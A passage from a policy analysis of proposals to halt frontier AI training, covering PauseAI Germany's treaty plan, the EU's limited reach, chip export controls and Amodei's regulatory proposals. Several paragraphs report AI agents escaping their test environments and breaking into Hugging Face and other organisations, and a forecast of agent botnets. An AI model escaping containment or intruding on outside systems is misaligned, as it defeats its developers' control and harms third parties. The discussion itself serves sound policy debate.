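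The leaders' proposal includes several parts of PauseAI Germany's plan, such as thresholds, verification and an international body. But the leaders' institution would call a meeting when AI crosses a threshold, while PauseAI Germany's agency could refuse permission to train.

On 9 November, eight days after the Berlin rally, nine governments and nine companies backed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), in which developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their own models, "including during training and internal use". The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the German company Black Forest Labs. Germany is not among the governments, but the list is so short that its absence does not prove it objected. The declaration gives no government the right to order a shutdown, so the power to stop a training run would stay with the developers.

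| | PauseAI Germany's register entry | September declaration, with Merz | Paris Declaration, without Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | Ban on superintelligence | None | None |
| Training runs | Agency approves or refuses | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to stop their own |
| Thresholds | Company needs approval | States meet | Not mentioned |
| Tests before release | Independent | Mandatory, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
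| Verification | International mechanisms | A possible task for a new institution | An urgent priority, without a mechanism |

Wildberger comes closest to the group's institutional design. In early September, after the incidents with AI agents, he called for international oversight modelled on nuclear oversight and said "the risks are real", according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). An agency like the real IAEA would inspect and report, so a minister can support one and still oppose requiring a licence for training. His government's rejection of a pause later that month suggests that this is roughly Germany's position.

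The group wants Merz and Wildberger to pursue the agreement through Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul. ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Wadephul criticised the AI companies' reliance on voluntary commitments at the United Nations on 26 September. He wanted better testing before release and a duty to report security flaws. Both measures would apply to models that companies have already trained.

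The activists' best line comes from Steinmeier, who asked at Peking University on 29 October how people can set limits to a technology of their own making "before it sets limits to us". He also called for prudent use of AI and hoped for a dialogue with China about it, according to 凤凰网's *德国总统访问中国科学院* (2026). Much of the coverage treated AI as a side issue. Lee's *Germany’s Steinmeier says China must avoid one-sided benefits in economic ties* (2026) concentrated on trade, and Deutschlandfunk's *Steinmeier appelliert an China wegen Ukraine-Krieg und Handelskonflikt* (2026) led with peace and trade.

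Simon Sperl, who leads the group's policy work, praised Steinmeier for raising the subject with President Xi Jinping. The two were due to meet the day after the speech, and the reports from Beijing confirm only what Steinmeier said at the university. On the day of the rally he was in the news again for calling AI the "technology question of the 21st century" and warning about its effects on democratic societies, as *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026) reports. A German president can draw attention to a problem, but the office is largely ceremonial and the government conducts negotiations.

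The activists also point to Britain, where a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence has been before the House of Commons since 8 September. They note that nobody has introduced anything comparable in the Bundestag. A national ban would not have to wait for a treaty, and it would give the members of parliament whose offices they contact something to vote on. However, the international agreement is currently the only legislative project PauseAI Germany lists in the lobby register.

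## Whether an EU power to halt training would work

PauseAI Germany's proposed agency could refuse a training run in any country that had signed the treaty. An EU halting power of the kind the WeMove Europe petition implies would have a much shorter reach, because most of the companies the campaigners worry about train their models outside the EU. In September 2026, after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke in favour of slowing AI development, members of the European Parliament were divided over her plans, and sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are based outside the EU, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

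### Reach outside Europe

If the Californian company from the earlier example were training a model in a Texas data centre, the EU could not enforce an order to halt the run. It could enforce such an order against Mistral, a French developer, if Mistral trained a large enough model in Europe. But Mistral's models trail the best American and Chinese ones, so the power would work best against companies that are behind the frontier.

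Advocates could answer that the EU could act without entering the data centre, by barring a company from selling any AI model in Europe if it had carried out an unapproved training run anywhere in the world. The EU has already adopted a law of this type, which bars goods such as coffee and beef produced on recently deforested land in any country. But it has postponed that law more than once, partly because trading partners objected, and the United States would presumably object much more strongly to a European rule on AI training.

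Carrying out the threat would hurt Europe too. In her speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). She wants European factories, hospitals and farms to use AI, and much of that AI will be American. A company that expected its next model to earn more than its European sales could leave, and its European customers would lose a tool they relied on.

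The EU's reach may grow, because the Commission wants to triple computing capacity in Europe through its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Inspectors could enter those data centres. But developers can choose where to train, and an EU power to halt training would give them a reason to do it outside the EU.

### The machines that make the chips

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI addressed the objection about reach when he spoke in the Parliament in February. Chip makers need lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to produce the advanced chips used to train AI models. The machines contain precision optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Fournes described this dependence as leverage that "already exists," according to PauseAI.

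Fournes is right that the industry depends on ASML, which is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But the AI Office has no control over their export. The EU has a common list of sensitive goods that need an export licence, and national governments decide on each licence. For ASML's machines, that means the Dutch government. Germany has less say than he implied, because Zeiss can normally ship its optics to ASML within the EU's single market without an export licence. The EU could ban exports itself through sanctions, as it has done with Russia, but every member state would have to agree.

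The US government also has influence over ASML. The company makes the light source, a crucial part of its most advanced machines, in San Diego, and the US claims authority over some foreign products that contain American technology. Largely under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling those machines to China. Export controls on the machines can therefore restrict a country's access to advanced chips. But in this case the Netherlands acted with the United States, and acting against American companies would be much harder.

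The controls would also be too slow to stop a particular training run. If the Dutch government refused every new licence tomorrow, the Californian company would still finish its run on chips it already had, and chip makers in Taiwan would keep using their installed machines. A shortage would take years to develop. ASML could cause one sooner by withholding spare parts and maintenance, but then the makers of phones, cars and medical scanners would run short of chips too.

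Fournes's argument works better for a treaty. The Dutch government could, for example, grant licences only to chip makers that recorded who bought their AI chips, which would help inspectors find large training runs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for halting dangerous AI development, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider verification essential because the parties would not trust one another. But their proposal, which PauseAI Germany suggests as a possible solution, would have the United States and China lead the coalition, with the EU in a supporting role.

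### Data protection and the Paris Agreement

Fournes also cited two cases in which he said Europe had made progress without American support. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changed how companies around the world handle personal data, and countries concluded the Paris climate agreement "despite years of American resistance".

The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It had effects elsewhere because big companies wanted European customers and often found it easier to change their practices everywhere. This precedent is a good argument for setting conditions on models sold in Europe, as the AI Act does, but a weaker one for halting training, because a company could comply with the GDPR and keep growing, whereas a halt would stop it from developing its next product.

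The GDPR has also had much less effect on companies that do not need European customers. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, gathered photographs of Europeans from the internet. Several European authorities fined it but have had trouble collecting the money. An AI company that left the European market would pose a similar problem.

The history of the Paris Agreement helps Fournes's case less than he suggested. The Obama administration helped negotiate it, and a joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014 did a lot to make it possible. The United States has since left twice and rejoined once. The agreement survived both departures, which supports Fournes's advice to have a framework ready for when American administrations change. But each country sets its own climate target under the agreement, and no international body can order a power station to close. A treaty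 on the same terms would let each country decide how much frontier training to allow.

Climate policy also works better than a pause would when some countries don't take part. Emissions cuts reduce warming even if one country refuses to make them, but a single country that kept training frontier models could still build a system that nobody can control. The others would have gained some time, and perhaps reduced the pressure to race, but they would still be in danger.

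In February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The White House has since moved a little by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of a treaty that could stop a training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Harm before release

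Supporters of the AI Act's present approach can argue that release is the right time to intervene. Evaluators can then test a finished model, so regulators do not have to guess what a training run will produce. Most criminals cannot misuse a model until its developer releases it. A company also has less reason to pay to train a model if it expects regulators to keep it off the market.

A European sales ban on the models that escaped in the summer of 2026 would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, because the companies were running the models themselves.

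Amodei thinks the next incidents could be much worse. In September he warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that breached Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The danger he describes would begin when a company ran the agents, whether or not it ever sold them. Other experts may find his forecast too gloomy.

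Theft is another danger before release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including states. A company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and that one to build another, so a regulator that waited for a release could miss several generations. Von der Leyen singled out this process, recursive self-improvement, when she said that the companies' own chief executives wanted to slow down.

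These dangers justify supervising models before release, but not all of them justify stopping training. The agents escaped during tests, so the most direct remedy would have been to isolate the testing environment better. An order to stop training would have helped only if someone had foreseen the escapes, and companies run tests partly to discover such behaviour. The incidents therefore support a power to suspend a particular project when its developer cannot contain the model. They are weaker evidence for banning all large training runs in advance. To justify such a ban, campaigners also need to show that containment will fail once models become capable enough, which the summer's escapes make more plausible but do not prove.

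Stopping a training run partway through is at least feasible. OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused training its most capable models in September (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). A developer can usually resume later from a saved version of the model if it decides this is safe.

### Helping companies slow down, or making them

Von der Leyen told the Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She gave no date for the meeting and did not name the labs, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). The European Commission's summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists the meeting alongside work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning,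 but does not list a new legal power over training.

Cooperation has advantages for the EU. The companies know far more about their models than the Commission does, and they can stop their own training runs in any country. The Commission could also help the companies by telling them in advance which safety agreements it would accept under competition law, which it enforces. The EU treaties prohibit agreements between companies that limit "technical development", so rivals that agreed to slow down together might be breaking that law. Amodei asked Washington for a similar waiver in September, in an essay that did not mention Europe.

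A voluntary slowdown is weak because companies can stay out of it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call on the day he made it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely. If Meta kept going, the others would be under pressure to start again. Companies that joined could also cheat, since outsiders have little way to check a private promise. OpenAI's own pause, for example, became public about two months after it happened.

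Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, welcomed von der Leyen's directness. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had not set clear red lines or said what Europe would do "if a system cannot be shown to remain under meaningful human control". Talks with the labs would not settle that unless the EU also decided what to do when they refused.

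In his essay of 30 November, Amodei goes further than von der Leyen did. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Parekh, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain capability thresholds without safety and security to match. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret.

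Anthropic's June framework already proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments, a power that OpenAI's rival plan did not give its evaluator, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training too, a notable change for Anthropic. This power is closer to a veto, because a company would not necessarily need permission before every run, though Parekh considers it close to a licence to train.

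Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. PauseAI can answer the first by saying that its treaty would also bind those states, if they signed and inspectors could check. The third is harder to resolve. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. His plan lets work continue until an agency finds a reason to block it, whereas the petition would require a company to prove safety before it can build.

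| | Can a public authority stop a training run? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's offer | No new power | None |
| OpenAI's November essay | No government role | Companies share limits on capability and raise them as they prove safeguards |
| Amodei's November proposal | Yes, through an agency | Capabilities exceed safety and security |
| WeMove Europe petition | Yes, through the EU | Dangerous capabilities, or no proof of safety |

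Amodei intends his principles for countries outside the United States as well, so European lawmakers could borrow them. But they would face the same problem of reach, and the power would have the most effect if the United States held it. It is uncertain whether the United States will adopt it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for safety, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he had shown little sympathy for the tech leaders' warnings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026).

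### What a halt would cost European companies

European companies fear that controls intended for American labs would hurt them. The day after von der Leyen's speech, Schulzki-Haddouti (2026) reported in *Wie KI-Kontrolle den europäischen Mittelstand treffen könnte* that the calls for AI control worried European companies as well as the labs, but for quite different reasons. The *Mittelstand* is the small and medium-sized firms that make up much of the German economy.

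A training licence would hardly affect most of these firms directly. A machine builder that adapts an existing model for its factory would use far fewer than 10^25 operations. The greater risk is that an American company would respond to a European order by withholding its models from Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it held back a new model that handled both images and text, citing unpredictable European regulation.

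For these firms, a worldwide pause could be easier to accept than an EU order that American companies ignored. Under a worldwide pause, a factory in Stuttgart and its competitor in Ohio would both keep using today's models. If the EU acted alone, the competitor might get the next model while the Stuttgart factory did not. A worldwide pause would deny everyone the benefits of better models, including any medical advances, but it would not make European firms fall behind.

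If the EU required approval for training runs above 10^25 operations, the European developer Mistral might need permission to build models that its American rivals had already surpassed. PauseAI's demonstrators in February asked for a pause only on work "beyond the current state of the art", which would let Mistral catch up with those rivals but not overtake them.

### Who benefits from talk of catastrophe

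Some critics suspect that the labs' warnings serve their own interests. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale" in von der Leyen's speech. Pajot's *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, a briefing for the French think tank Ifri, examines the strategies behind the industry's sudden consensus on safety.

The companies do have something to gain. Warnings about a product's enormous power can impress investors. Big labs can afford testing requirements that would ruin a small competitor, and a waiver from competition law would let them coordinate in ways regulators normally forbid. Even a pause would protect the leading companies while it lasted.

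But the companies are less united than the introduction to Pajot's briefing suggests when it describes the industry's giants calling in unison for a pause and regulation. Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown, and Amodei supports regulation but rejects a pause. A self-interested warning can also be true, and the break-ins at outside organisations did happen. The criticism is more useful as advice on designing a power to halt training. If the labs wrote the capability thresholds and chose the evaluators, they could keep out competitors while approving their own training runs. Independent evaluators and published reasons for each decision would make that harder.

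Rights groups have focused on a different part of the law. In the first half of 2026, 40 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* against the changes to the AI Act that the EU was then negotiating, but the letter did not mention frontier training. The signatories wanted companies to keep registering high-risk AI systems in a public database. They also objected to weaker safeguards for medical AI and to limits on the power of fundamental rights bodies to demand documents.

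They were concerned about systems that already affect people, such as biometric identification and AI in schools. There is a good case for putting these first, because the harms are easier to document, the EU has clear authority over systems in use on its territory, and the Commission has few staff to spare. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, thought it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook".

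The two causes can cooperate, as PauseAI and Pull the Plug did when they marched together in London. They could still clash over how to create a halting power. More than 133 organisations and experts had urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act, and the open letter's signatories believed the negotiations had confirmed their fears. Adding a halting power to the Act would mean reopening it again, which would give governments and companies another chance to weaken the rest of the Act. Campaigners could avoid this by asking for a separate law.
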